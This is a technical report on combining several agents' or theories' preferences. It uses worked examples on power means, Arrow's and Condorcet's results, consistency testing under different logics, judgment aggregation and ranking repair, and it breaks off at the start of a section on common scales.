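# Combining several agents' preferences into one: how the choice of mean, logic, simplicity measure and optimisation method changes the result

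## What is being combined, and by what standards

Preference aggregation turns several rankings or scores of the same options into one that a person or machine can act on. The inputs may come from different people, rival moral theories, or one decision-maker's separate goals. Formal study began in the eighteenth century, when Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda compared voting systems. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field the framework that most researchers still use.

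In this report, an *objective* is anything that ranks or scores options and has to be combined with others. The *aggregate* is the single ranking, score or set of principles that results. Combining objectives requires technical choices, such as which average to use and which scale to put the numbers on. These choices can change which option wins even when every input stays the same.

### Where the task arises

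In social choice theory, a cluster of models and results about collective decisions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*), the objectives are the preferences or welfare of individuals. Under moral uncertainty, they are moral theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) considers a decision-maker who has some credence (degree of belief) in each of several theories and has to act without knowing which is right. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy for choosing actions from numerical rewards. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) gives each stakeholder a separate reward function and looks for policies that serve them all. Anyone who attributes values to an agent also has to weigh competing criteria for a good interpretation. June Ku does this in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*,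 a proposal that also merges the attributed utilities of many people.

The same mathematics covers all four, but its assumptions don't suit them equally well. Equal weights are natural for voters, but much less so for moral theories when the decision-maker finds one theory nearly certain and another barely credible.

### Rankings, utilities and lotteries

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, must live with one of four options. The table gives their *utilities*, which are numbers that measure how good each option is by one objective.

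| Option | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| X | 60 | 60 | 29 |
| Y | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 25 |

A and B agree about everything. C disagrees with them about every pair of options except X and Z, where all three prefer X. For now, we make the large assumption that the columns share a scale, so that 40 means the same for C as for A, and that zero marks the same level for everyone.

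If we keep only the order of the numbers, A and B rank the options W, X, Z, Y and C ranks them Y, X, Z, W. Such preferences are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank the options but don't measure the distances between them. As MacAskill and colleagues put it, any strictly increasing transformation of the numbers represents an ordinal objective equally well, so C's 10 for W could just as well be 24. *Cardinal* preferences also fix how large the differences are. On the interval scale, the usual cardinal case, we may only multiply all of an objective's numbers by a positive constant and add a constant. We can then say that C loses more going from X to W (19 points) than from Y to X (11 points), whatever the units.

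Some objectives do not come with cardinal numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of Kantian ethics, which sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, but does not specify whether murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

With rankings alone, aggregation runs into trouble early. Condorcet noticed that majority voting can go round in a circle. Let one voter rank three options x, y, z, a second y, z, x, and a third z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority has no best option although each voter has one. Arrow's theorem generalises the difficulty. For three or more options and two or more people, no rule can do all of the following:

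- accept every possible combination of individual rankings;
- always return a complete ranking without circles;
- follow any strict preference that everyone shares;
- settle each pair of options by looking only at how people rank that pair;
- avoid giving one person's strict preferences the final word on every pair.

Amartya Sen, among others, concluded that rankings contain too little information for a planner to judge what is best for a group. Sen also showed that using cardinal utilities instead is not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. The utilities must also be comparable between agents in some respect. Familiar rules such as adding up utilities or protecting the worst-off person then meet all of Arrow's conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

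A preference is only a comparison between two things, and the standard way to get cardinal numbers from such comparisons is to use lotteries. A *lottery* yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* defines its *expected utility* as the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if someone's preferences among lotteries obey a few axioms, there are utilities such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

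For example, suppose C can choose between X for certain and a lottery between Y, C's best option, and W, C's worst. C takes the lottery if the chance of Y is high, takes X if it is low, and is indifferent at some probability in between. With the numbers in C's column of the table, that probability is 19/30, because 19/30 × 40 + 11/30 × 10 = 29. The 29 therefore represents X's position between C's worst and best options, as shown by C's attitude to risk. The 10 and the 40 are a free choice of zero and unit; 0 and 1 would also work, and would put X at about 0.63. Nothing in the procedure links C's numbers to A's. John Harsanyi nevertheless based a well-known argument for adding utilities on expected utility.

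### Pareto dominance

Some comparisons need no common scale. An option is *Pareto-dominated* when another is at least as good by every objective and better by at least one. X dominates Z because it scores 60 against Z's 50 for both A and B, and 29 against 25 for C. No other option in the table dominates anything, because W is best for A and B but worst for C, and Y is the reverse. The undominated options, here W, X and Y, form the *Pareto set*.

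Dominance is a weak test that compares options in pairs. It eliminates Z only because X dominates it. It doesn't rank Z against Y, since A and B prefer Z while C prefers Y, and an aggregate may reasonably rank either one higher. In this example, dominance removes one of the four options but doesn't resolve the disagreement over the other three. Choosing among them requires trading one agent's loss against another's gain.

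### The power mean

The most common way to make that trade is to average the utilities. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes adding them up and picking the largest sum, which comes to the same thing, as the most commonly accepted method across the behavioural sciences, philosophy and AI development. But the ordinary average is one member of a family. For n objectives with utilities u₁ to uₙ, the *power mean* with exponent p is

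$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

To compute it, raise each utility to the power p, average the results, and undo the power at the end. The exponent sets how much the worst-off objective counts. Three cases matter most:

- At p = 1 the powers do nothing, and the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Economists call this utilitarian welfare.
- At p = 0 the formula breaks down, because 1/p has no value there, but as p approaches 0 the mean approaches the *geometric mean*: multiply the n utilities and take the n-th root. This is Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash.
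- As p goes to minus infinity, the mean approaches the smallest utility in the list. This is egalitarian welfare.

Option W at p = −1 shows why the smallest number dominates the mean. The powers are 1/100, 1/100 and 1/10, so C's term already makes up five-sixths of the total, and the mean is 25. At more negative exponents, A's and B's terms become negligible compared with C's.

Kim and colleagues define the power mean only for exponents up to 1 and strictly positive utilities. The restriction to positive numbers matters because a single zero makes the product zero, and negative numbers have no sensible fractional powers. For negative exponents, a zero would mean dividing by zero. John D. Cook (2009) sets the mean to zero in that case, which in effect lets any agent with a utility of zero veto an option. In the permitted range, the mean never falls as p rises. W's mean rises from 10 at minus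 infinity to 25 at −1, 46.4 at 0 and 70 at 1. Y's mean is 40 throughout because all its utilities are equal.

The three cases give three simple rules for choosing between options: by the largest sum, the largest product or the largest minimum. *Balancing Act* (2024) applies these rules to candidate reward functions. Here is the arithmetic for the example.

| Option | Sum | Arithmetic mean | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
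|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100 + 100 + 10 = 210 | **70** | 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 | 46.4 | 10 |
| X | 60 + 60 + 29 = 149 | 49.7 | 60 × 60 × 29 = 104,400 | **47.1** | 29 |
| Y | 40 + 40 + 40 = 120 | 40 | 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 | 40 | **40** |
| Z | 50 + 50 + 25 = 125 | 41.7 | 50 × 50 × 25 = 62,500 | 39.7 | 25 |

Each rule selects a different option, and the step from X to W shows why. A and B gain 40 points each and C loses 19, so the sum rises by 61. The product depends on ratios. A's and B's utilities each grow by a factor of 5/3, which multiplies the product by about 2.78, but C's shrinks by a factor of 2.9, so the product is slightly lower under W than under X. The minimum depends only on C's utility here, because C is the worst-off agent under both W and X. C does better under X than under W, and better still under Y.

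W loses only narrowly under the geometric mean. If C's utility for W had been 11 instead of 10, W's product would have been 110,000 and W would have won, with no change in anyone's ranking. On these numbers, the winning margins under the arithmetic mean and the minimum are much wider. So a modest error in measuring one agent's utility can matter as much as the choice of exponent. Kim and colleagues also warn that small changes in the exponent, p, can sometimes lead to dramatically different policies.

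None of the three rules picks Z. With positive utilities, no power mean with a finite exponent ranks a dominated option first, because raising one agent's utility always raises the mean. The minimum can tie a dominated option for first place. For example, it rates (40, 40, 40) and (90, 90, 40) as equal, although the second dominates the first. The usual fix is *leximin*, which breaks such ties by comparing the utility of the second-worst-off agent, then the third, and so on.

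Researchers who train systems on several people's preferences have adopted these rules largely unchanged. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses all three to merge several parties' reward functions, with the geometric mean as its main example. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also takes the geometric mean as its standard case of a welfare function that balances fairness with efficiency. There is an axiomatic case for the family as a whole, but other families are also in use. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with the *generalised Gini welfare function*, which sorts the utilities from worst to best and takes a weighted sum with more weight on the worse positions. With equal weights this function is the arithmetic mean, and it approaches leximin as the weights get steeper.

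The two families share their end points, but in the example they differ on the compromises in between. Let w be the Gini weight on the worst position. W scores 100 − 90w, X scores 60 − 31w and Y always scores 40. W leads until w reaches two-thirds, where W and Y tie at 40 and X scores 39.3. Y leads at higher weights, so X, which scores highest under the geometric mean, never wins. Whoever picks a family of averages therefore excludes some compromises before setting any parameter.

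### Fidelity, coherence and simplicity

An average produces an aggregate but gives no reason to accept it. Three standards recur in the literature, and they can conflict.

*Fidelity* is how closely the aggregate matches the preferences that went into it. A crude way to measure it is to count the pairs of options that the aggregate and each agent rank in the same order. Four options make six pairs, so three agents hold 18 pairwise preferences between them. The arithmetic mean ranks the options W, X, Z, Y and matches 13 of the 18. The geometric mean (X, W, Y, Z) matches 11, and the minimum (Y, X, Z, W) matches 8. The arithmetic mean is the most faithful by this count, but it matches only one of C's six preferences. The geometric mean matches three of C's and four each of A's and B's, so it comes first if fidelity is measured by the agent whose preferences are matched least. Choosing a measure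 of fidelity therefore raises the aggregation problem again. I don't think any measure avoids this, because each has to combine mismatches across agents somehow.

Using fidelity as the standard also assumes that the preferences deserve to be matched. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this for AI systems. They argue that preferences fail to capture much of what people value, and that people's reported preferences, once aggregated, may not track welfare or what is morally acceptable. They would prefer that the people concerned negotiate the norms for each system.

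*Coherence* is freedom from contradiction by a stated standard. One weak standard is acyclicity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines as the absence of any series of options in which each is strictly better than the next and the last is strictly better than the first. Condorcet's three voters each have acyclic preferences, but their majority preferences form a cycle, so coherent inputs don't guarantee a coherent aggregate. A rule that ranks options by giving each a single number avoids cycles, because no number is greater than itself. The axioms of expected utility are stricter because they also constrain preferences among lotteries, so an acyclic aggregate can still violate them. Whether an aggregate should satisfy these axioms is disputed, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that a rational agent need not.

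An aggregate's *simplicity* is how briefly it can be described in a stated language. Some authors call this compactness, a word that has unrelated technical meanings in topology and logic. "Choose the largest sum" is a short description in any language that has addition, and its length doesn't depend on the number of options, whereas a list of verdicts grows with each option added. The language must be stated because a rule that takes one word in one vocabulary may take a page in another.

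An aggregate can do well on all three standards and still be a bad one, so one set of inputs is not enough to judge a rule. Consider the rule "do whatever A prefers". It is as short as a rule can be, its rankings are as coherent as A's, and in the example it gives the same ranking as the arithmetic mean, with the same 13 agreements out of 18. The two rules give different rankings only when the inputs change. If B had the same utilities as C, the sums would be 120 for W, 118 for X, 120 for Y and 100 for Z. The arithmetic mean would then tie W and Y for first place, while A's rule would still put W alone in first place.

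The decisions come up in roughly the following order, because circular preferences have no utilities to rescale, and an average of utilities means little until they share a scale.

1. Which logic to use in testing the preferences for consistency, and how to repair those that fail.
2. How to put the objectives on a common scale.
3. Which exponent to give the power mean.
4. How to treat uncertainty, including whether to average over agents or over chance first.
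5. Whether to compute one weighted score or keep the whole Pareto set.
6. How to measure simplicity, and how much fidelity to give up for it.

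## Testing preferences for consistency and repairing them

Whether a set of preferences is consistent depends on which statements the language can express and which ways of preferring are possible in the logic. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, make this explicit with a *satisfaction system*, which consists of a language of statements, a set of models, and a relation that specifies which models satisfy which statements. A set of statements is consistent if at least one model satisfies all of them.

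In the simplest system for preferences, the statements have the form "I prefer a to b" and the models are total orders, which are complete rankings of the options. Other systems describe each option by its features and restrict how the features may combine. A weighted sum multiplies each feature by a fixed non-negative weight and adds the results. A *lexicographic* model compares two options on the most important feature and uses the next feature only to break ties, as a dictionary does with letters.

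Take choices about whom to rescue from an accident. The table shows how three sets of statements fare under each kind of model.

| Statements | Total order | Weighted sum | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 adults and 3 children over 5 adults; 3 adults and 3 children over 5 children | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |
| 4 adults over 2 adults and 2 children; 4 children over 2 adults and 2 children | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
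| x over y; y over z; z over x | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

In the first row, equal weights give a score of 6 against 5 both times. A lexicographic model fails because the first statement requires children to come first and the second requires adults to come first. No weights fit the second row, because an adult would have to count for more than a child and a child for more than an adult. But someone who makes both statements hasn't contradicted themselves in any ordinary sense, since they may dislike splitting a rescue between the two groups, which a weighted sum of head counts can't express. When preferences fail one of the stricter tests, the problem may be the choice of models.

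### What the tests cost to run

Preferences are consistent with a total order if they contain no cycles. A computer can check this by drawing an arrow from each option to every option it beats and looking for a path that returns to its start. This takes time proportional to the number of options and arrows. Incomplete preferences can pass because the test doesn't need an arrow between every pair of options. Linear programming can test whether preferences fit a weighted sum, and there is also a fast test for lexicographic models.

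A small generalisation of lexicographic models is much harder to test. George and Ozaki's *hierarchical* models allow several features to share a level, so a person can compare the total number of humans first and the number of children second. George and Ozaki prove that deciding whether any such model fits a set of statements is NP-complete, even with only three statements. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

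The proof encodes the known hard problem of deciding whether some of a list of positive integers add up to a target. For example, if the list is 3, 5, 8 and the target is 11, there is one feature for each integer and one for the target. The first of three preference statements forces the target's feature to matter. The other two together express indifference between an option with 3, 5 and 8 on the integer features and 0 on the target's, and an option with zeros on the integer features and 11 on the target's. These two options are equal only in a model that puts the target's feature on the same level as the features for integers that add up to 11. Since 3 and 8 add up to 11, the statements are consistent, but finding such a group in a long list can take a very long time.

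People also attach conditions to their preferences. A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, records which value of each feature someone prefers, given the values of certain other features and with everything else equal. A diner might prefer fish to meat, white wine with fish, and red wine with meat. Each preference allows an improving swap, which changes one feature to a preferred value. The diner can therefore move from meat with white wine to meat with red, then to fish with red, and then to fish with white.

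The network is inconsistent if a series of improving swaps can return to its start. This can happen only if the dependencies between features form a cycle. Preferences that are reasonable on their own can then be inconsistent when merged. Suppose A wants to be at the same party as B, B wants to avoid A, and someone merges both wishes into one network. With two parties to choose from, either A or B always gains by moving, so the swaps never end.

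Checking a general CP-net for consistency is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. If the dependencies between features aren't circular, the best outcome is easy to find by settling the independent features first and then the ones that depend on them, but comparing two given outcomes is still NP-hard. George and Ozaki consider CP-nets perhaps the most convincing of the earlier models of preference, but less tractable, and work with hierarchical models instead.

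### Why a cycle is a problem

The traditional argument against cyclic preferences is the *money pump*. Suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and would pay a pound for each improvement. Starting with z, they pay a pound to swap it for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z. They now have z again and are three pounds poorer.

Critics point out that a person who foresees the whole sequence can refuse the first trade, and that a person who never meets such a trader loses nothing. Foresight doesn't help in some versions of the money pump, but these rely on further assumptions about how the person plans ahead. So the argument shows that cyclic preferences are exploitable under some conditions, not that they are irrational.

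The case against cyclic preferences is stronger for an aggregate than for a person. Suppose Condorcet's three voters, whose majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, decide by two successive votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first vote is between x and y, x wins but then loses to z. If it is between y and z, the final winner is x, and if it is between x and z, the final winner is y. The chair can therefore obtain any of the three outcomes by choosing the order of the votes, and this requires no trader, payment or lack of foresight.

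Some objectives come only as a record of choices, without any statements. Economists test such records with the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). A buyer who chooses one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. A record violates GARP if a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle a to bundle b, yet the buyer once chose b when a would have cost strictly less. By a theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat, a record satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good explains every choice in it.

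For example, a charity buys meals and vaccines. When a meal costs 1 and a vaccine 2, it buys 2 meals and 4 vaccines for 10. When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 meals and 2 vaccines, again for 10. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 8, so each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, and the charity's choices violate GARP.

Afriat's *efficiency index* measures how serious the violation is. The method multiplies every budget by the same factor before comparing bundles, and the index is the largest factor at which the violations disappear. Here it is 0.8, because neither bundle costs less than the reduced budget of 8. An index of 0.99 would suggest a slip, whereas 0.8 suggests that something other than a stable utility function drove the choices. A high index is weak evidence of consistency if the budgets hardly overlapped, since almost any choices would then pass.

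### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

With only two options, there is a good case for majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that handles every pattern of votes, treats all voters and both options alike, and responds positively to changes of vote, breaking ties in the direction of the change (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). With three or more options, Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem undermine this case.

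The five conditions of Arrow's theorem, in the order the first section lists them, are usually called universal domain, ordering, the Pareto principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and non-dictatorship. Every rule must break at least one, so the theorem is also a guide to which conditions each rule breaks. Pairwise majority voting breaks ordering. The Borda count, which awards points according to position, always returns a ranking but breaks independence.

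In the running example without the dominated option Z, A and B rank the options W, X, Y, and C ranks them Y, X, W. With two points for a first place and one for a second, W gets 4, X gets 3 and Y gets 2. If C moves X above Y, X rises to 4 and ties with W, although no one has changed how they rank W against X. An agent who understands the rule can therefore gain by misreporting a preference about a third option.

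Another solution is to give up universal domain and accept only some combinations of rankings. The rankings of A, B and C form a harmless combination because we can place the options on a line in the order W, X, Y so that each agent likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Duncan Black showed that majority voting can't produce a cycle when preferences have this *single-peaked* shape and the number of voters is odd. For A, B and C, the majority ranking is W, X, Y. But designers can't count on every group of objectives having this shape.

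The same difficulty arises for judgments. In *Arizona v. Fulminante*, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether to revise a trial because of a coerced confession. Legal doctrine required revision if the confession was coerced (p) and affected the outcome (q). Porello (2017), in *Logics for modelling collective attitudes*, reduces the case to the votes of three of the nine justices. The symbol ∧ means "and".

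| | p | q | p ∧ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Justice 2 | yes | no | no |
| Justice 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the *discursive dilemma*, each justice is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects their conjunction. The court revises the trial if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion itself, but not if each justice draws a conclusion and the court votes on that.

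As with Arrow's theorem, the problem extends beyond majority voting. The list of propositions under judgment is called the *agenda*. According to *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, for certain kinds of agenda, no procedure can treat all individuals alike, decide every proposition by the same standard, and always give a complete and consistent result.

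Whether majority voting is safe for an agenda depends on the size of the contradictions the agenda contains. A *minimally inconsistent* set is an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if we remove any member, such as {p, q, not (p ∧ q)}. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe showed that majority voting is safe exactly when every such set on the agenda has at most two members, and *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (Porello, 2017) extends this result to several other logics. Any two majorities share at least one person, so if majorities accept two propositions that contradict each other, somebody accepts both and was already inconsistent. Three majorities need not share a member, so they can accept three propositions that are inconsistent together even if every voter is consistent.

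A higher threshold restores the overlap. If the largest minimally inconsistent set has k members and there are n voters, a proposition needs more than n − n/k votes to be accepted. For nine justices and k = 3, this is at least seven votes. Each accepted proposition then has at most two opponents, so any three have at most six opponents in total, and at least three justices accept all three. However, the court's judgments can now be incomplete, because with a vote of five to four it accepts neither p nor its negation.

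We can treat a ranking as a set of judgments of the form "x is better than y". Condorcet's cycle is then a minimally inconsistent set of three such judgments, and with m options the largest cycle has m judgments. A safe threshold must therefore exceed (m − 1)/m of the votes: two-thirds for three options, three-quarters for four, and 95% for twenty. With many options, a safe threshold is close to unanimity and will leave most pairs unranked.

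### Changing the logic

The argument about overlapping majorities suggests another remedy, which is to use a weaker logic in which a set of propositions is inconsistent only if two of them contradict each other. The results of majority voting would always be consistent under that logic.

Most changes of logic don't achieve this. Dietrich (2007), in *A generalised model of judgment aggregation*, built a single model that covers many logics, partly because classical logic handles conditionals badly, counting "if P then Q" as true whenever P is false. Impossibility results carry over to this general model. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, observes that the theorems require only a few elementary properties of the language and the logic.

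Dietrich's model assumes monotonicity, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Intuitionistic logic is monotonic and rejects the classical principle that every proposition is either true or false, but the court's votes produce the same contradiction in it. Extending classical logic doesn't remove the contradiction either, because a set that is contradictory in classical logic stays contradictory when we add more rules.

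Restricting the vote to claims about what must or may be the case does not help either. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, exclude plain factual claims from the agenda and still obtain an impossibility theorem. In modal logic, "necessarily p" is true at a possible world if p is true at every world accessible from it. The smallest ring their first theorem covers has four worlds, numbered 0 to 3. Each has access only to the next, and a separate starting world has access to 0 and 1.

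At the starting world, "necessarily p" then requires p at worlds 0 and 1, "necessarily necessarily p" requires p at 1 and 2, and "necessarily necessarily necessarily p" requires p at 2 and 3. Anyone who accepts the first and third statements must therefore accept the second. Accepting those two and rejecting the second gives a minimally inconsistent set of three judgments, which three judges can reach by voting, just as the justices did. For frames of this type, Nagai and Ono prove that a rule is a dictatorship if it always returns complete and consistent judgments, respects unanimity, and treats each statement and its negation symmetrically.

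The logics that do help are *substructural*, meaning that they drop one or more of classical logic's rules for handling premises. The rule of *weakening* lets us add an irrelevant premise to a valid argument, and *contraction* lets us use one premise several times. Linear logic drops both, which makes it suitable for reasoning about resources. If one euro buys a coffee, classical logic lets us conclude that we have the coffee and still have the euro, but linear logic doesn't.

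Without these rules, "and" splits into two connectives, which Porello interprets in terms of who supports a proposition. The *additive* conjunction, p & q, requires a single majority that accepts both p and q. The *multiplicative* conjunction, p ⊗ q, requires a majority for p and a majority for q, which may be different majorities. The justices in the table support p ⊗ q but not p & q.

Dropping weakening isn't enough by itself, because full linear logic still lets us infer p ⊗ q from p and q, and the contradiction returns with ⊗ in place of ∧. Consistency is guaranteed only if we also restrict the language to the additive connectives. These are the results in Porello's survey of the logics:

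| Logic used to judge the outcome | Is majority voting always consistent? |
|---|---|
| Classical or intuitionistic logic | no |
| Full linear logic, or its multiplicative fragment | no |
| Additive fragment of linear logic | yes |
| The same fragment plus contraction | yes |
| The same fragment plus weakening | no |
| Full relevant logic, which requires premises to bear on the conclusion | no |
| Additive fragment of relevant logic | yes |

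In the additive fragment of linear logic, without symbols for "true" and "false", every valid derivation involves exactly two formulas, so a contradiction never needs more than two propositions. Any two majorities share at least one agent, so if every agent's judgments are consistent, the majority's are too. Adding the weakening rule removes this guarantee because it allows derivations with more premises. Adding contraction preserves it because contraction can only reduce the number of premises.

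The drawback is that we lose every inference from two or more separate premises. For example, we can no longer infer p & q from p and q, or r from p, q and "if p & q, then r". We can still make inferences from a single premise, such as from p & q to p, or from p to "p or q" with the additive "or".

Porello lets the individuals reason in classical logic and applies the weaker standard only to the outcome of the vote. The reverse arrangement fails, since a result that is consistent in the additive fragment may be contradictory in classical logic. Without the weakening rule, a set containing both p and its negation can count as consistent if it also contains an unrelated proposition. Porello excludes such cases by requiring every subset to be consistent too.

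The two conjunctions explain the court's dilemma quite well. If the legal doctrine is "if p & q, then revise the trial", the court doesn't revise it, because no single majority accepts both premises. If the doctrine uses p ⊗ q instead, the court does revise it. If the doctrine contains both versions, the contradiction comes back. The logic only states the choice more precisely, and someone still has to decide which version is intended.

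Weakening the logic helps less with preferences. The step from "x is better than y" and "y is better than z" to "x is better than z" is an inference from separate premises, so it isn't valid in the additive fragment, and Condorcet's cycle counts as consistent. But the group still has no best option, and the chair can still obtain any outcome by choosing the order of the votes. A weaker logic may give a fair description of what a group believes, but a group that has to choose needs a ranking, or at least a top option.

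### Looking for a middle ground

Instead of a complete ranking, an aggregator can look for a smaller set of statements that everyone could live with. George and Ozaki call such a set a *middle ground* and define it by five conditions:

1. It is consistent and says something that could be false.
2. If the stakeholders' statements are consistent when taken together, it is equivalent to all of them combined.
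3. Each of its statements is compatible with each single statement of each stakeholder.
4. Each of its statements follows from what at least one stakeholder said.
5. No stronger set meets the first four conditions.

The conditions apply to any satisfaction system, so the result depends on the choice of models. Suppose one person would rather save 1 adult and 4 children than 2 adults, 3 children and 3 dogs, and another has the opposite preference. George and Ozaki informally suggest, as a statement between the two, that saving 1 adult and 4 children is at least as good as saving 2 adults and 3 children with no dogs.

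There may be no middle ground between stakeholders, or several that contradict each other. George and Ozaki give an example with none, using two features, x and y, and two stakeholders. One holds that having x alone is at least as good as having both, and the other holds the same about y alone. Under hierarchical models in which a level that combines both features scores only when both are present, each statement fits only a model in which that stakeholder's preferred feature is all that matters. Apart from trivial truths, everything that follows from either position conflicts with the other.

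Lexicographic models make it easy to check whether a middle ground exists, because only two candidate statements per feature need testing. Constructing the middle ground can still take exponential time with George and Ozaki's algorithm, and they leave open whether a faster one exists.

The running example shows a weakness in the definition. Suppose the models are total orders of all four options, and each agent states all six of its pairwise preferences. C disagrees with A and B about every pair except X and Z, so the only possible middle ground is "X is better than Z", which Pareto dominance had already established.

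If A and B state only "W over X, X over Z, Z over Y", and C states only "Y over X, X over Z, Z over W", their rankings are the same as before, because the missing comparisons follow from the ones they state. But condition 3 compares statements one at a time, and none of A's contradicts any of C's. A's and C's full rankings therefore each meet all five conditions and count as a middle ground, although they are almost exact opposites.

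George and Ozaki acknowledge that a middle ground may conflict with a stakeholder's statements taken together, and they raise the possibility of a stronger third condition. One simple precaution is to add every comparison that follows from an agent's statements before applying the test. The definition then returns only "X is better than Z" in the example, however the agents phrase their views. This result is faithful to everyone but doesn't help choose among W, X and Y. George and Ozaki accept that a middle ground may not be enough to make a decision, but they value it for preserving some agreement among all the stakeholders.

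### Repairing a contradiction

If the aggregate must be a ranking, we have to reverse some of the preferences that went into it. The simplest principle is to reverse as few as possible. If one person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle, so there are three equally small repairs. If we know how strongly the person holds each preference, we can reverse the weakest.

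*Belief merging* applies the same idea to several sources. In Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez's approach, as George and Ozaki describe it, an operator takes possibly conflicting beliefs and returns the set of beliefs closest to them that satisfies certain integrity constraints. For rankings, the constraint is that the result must be a total order, and a natural measure of the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. We must still choose how to combine the distances from different agents.

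There are six ways to rank W, X and Y. The table gives the distance of each from the agents' own rankings.

| Ranking | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Total | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y | 0 | 0 | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| X, W, Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | **2** |
| W, Y, X | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | **2** |
| X, Y, W | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Y, W, X | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Y, X, W | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

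Minimising the total distance selects W, X, Y, the ranking A and B already hold. John Kemeny proposed this rule in 1959. Minimising the largest distance leaves four rankings tied at 2. If we break the tie by the next-largest distance, as leximin does for utilities, two remain: X, W, Y and W, Y, X. Each has distances of 1, 1 and 2.

In this example, minimising the total distance can't produce a compromise. C's ranking is the exact reverse of the one A and B share, so each step towards it adds one reversal to A's distance and one to B's, but removes only one from C's. The total therefore rises with every step. If C had more weight than A and B combined, the result would be exactly C's ranking. Under moral uncertainty, the weights are credences, so when two theories are exactly opposed, the rule gives the more credible theory's ranking unchanged, whether the credences are 51% and 49% or 99%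 and 1%.

Minimising the worst distance does produce a compromise, but two rankings tie, one with X first and the other with X last. The utilities in the first section would distinguish them, since every agent finds X tolerable, but the distance counts only reversed pairs, not how much each reversal matters. The rule therefore needs a further tie-break, which decides whether the group ends up with W or X. Putting Z back doesn't help, because the tied rankings of all four options still leave W, X and Y in one of these two orders.

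Checking every ranking is impractical when there are many options, since ten options already allow more than 3.6 million rankings. Finding the ranking with the least total distance is NP-hard, but good solvers exist for an equivalent problem, *weighted MaxSAT*. It has hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and soft clauses, which each carry a penalty if broken. For rankings, the hard clauses require every pair to have exactly one order and forbid circles, and the soft clauses express the agents' preferences.

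In the example, "W over X" has a weight of 2 and "X over W" has a weight of 1, and likewise for the other pairs. The ranking W, X, Y has the lowest penalty, 3, which equals the least total distance. The advantage is that we can add other requirements as hard clauses. If W were illegal as a first choice, for instance, the remaining ranking with the lowest penalty would be X, W, Y, at 4.

A different kind of repair uses the margin, or size of the majority, for each pair of options. It gives each option a score, chosen by least squares so that the differences between scores are as close as possible to the margins. These differences form the *gradient* part of the data, and subtracting them from the margins leaves the *cyclic* part. For three options with a margin for every pair, each option's score is the sum of its margins divided by three.

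In Condorcet's cycle, every option wins once and loses once by the same margin, so all the scores are zero and the data are entirely cyclic. They support no ranking, and this method gives a tie, whereas counting reversals would give three possible repairs and only an arbitrary choice among them.

In the running example, W beats X, X beats Y and W beats Y, each by one vote. The scores are 2/3 for W, 0 for X and −2/3 for Y, so the method returns W, X, Y. The scores account for eight-ninths of the sum of squared margins. The remaining ninth is cyclic, even though the majority ranking contains no cycle, because the margins don't add up. W beats X by one vote and X beats Y by one vote, so W should beat Y by two votes, but it wins by only one. Data can therefore pass the acyclicity test and still be partly inconsistent by this standard, and the size of the cyclic part measures that inconsistency.

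Adding utilities never produces a cyclic part. In the totals, W beats X by 61, X beats Y by 29, and W beats Y by 90, the sum of the other two margins. The totals add up this way because each agent's own utility differences do. But adding utilities assumes that the three agents share a scale.

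## Putting the objectives on a common scale

So far the example has treated 40 for C as the same amount of utility as 40 for A. C's preferences among lotteries can't justify this, because they don't determine the zero or the unit of C's numbers. Any two sets of numbers that represent these preferences are related like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The two temperature scales have different zeros and units, but the warmer of two days and the larger of two rises in temperature are the same on both.

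### What each mean needs

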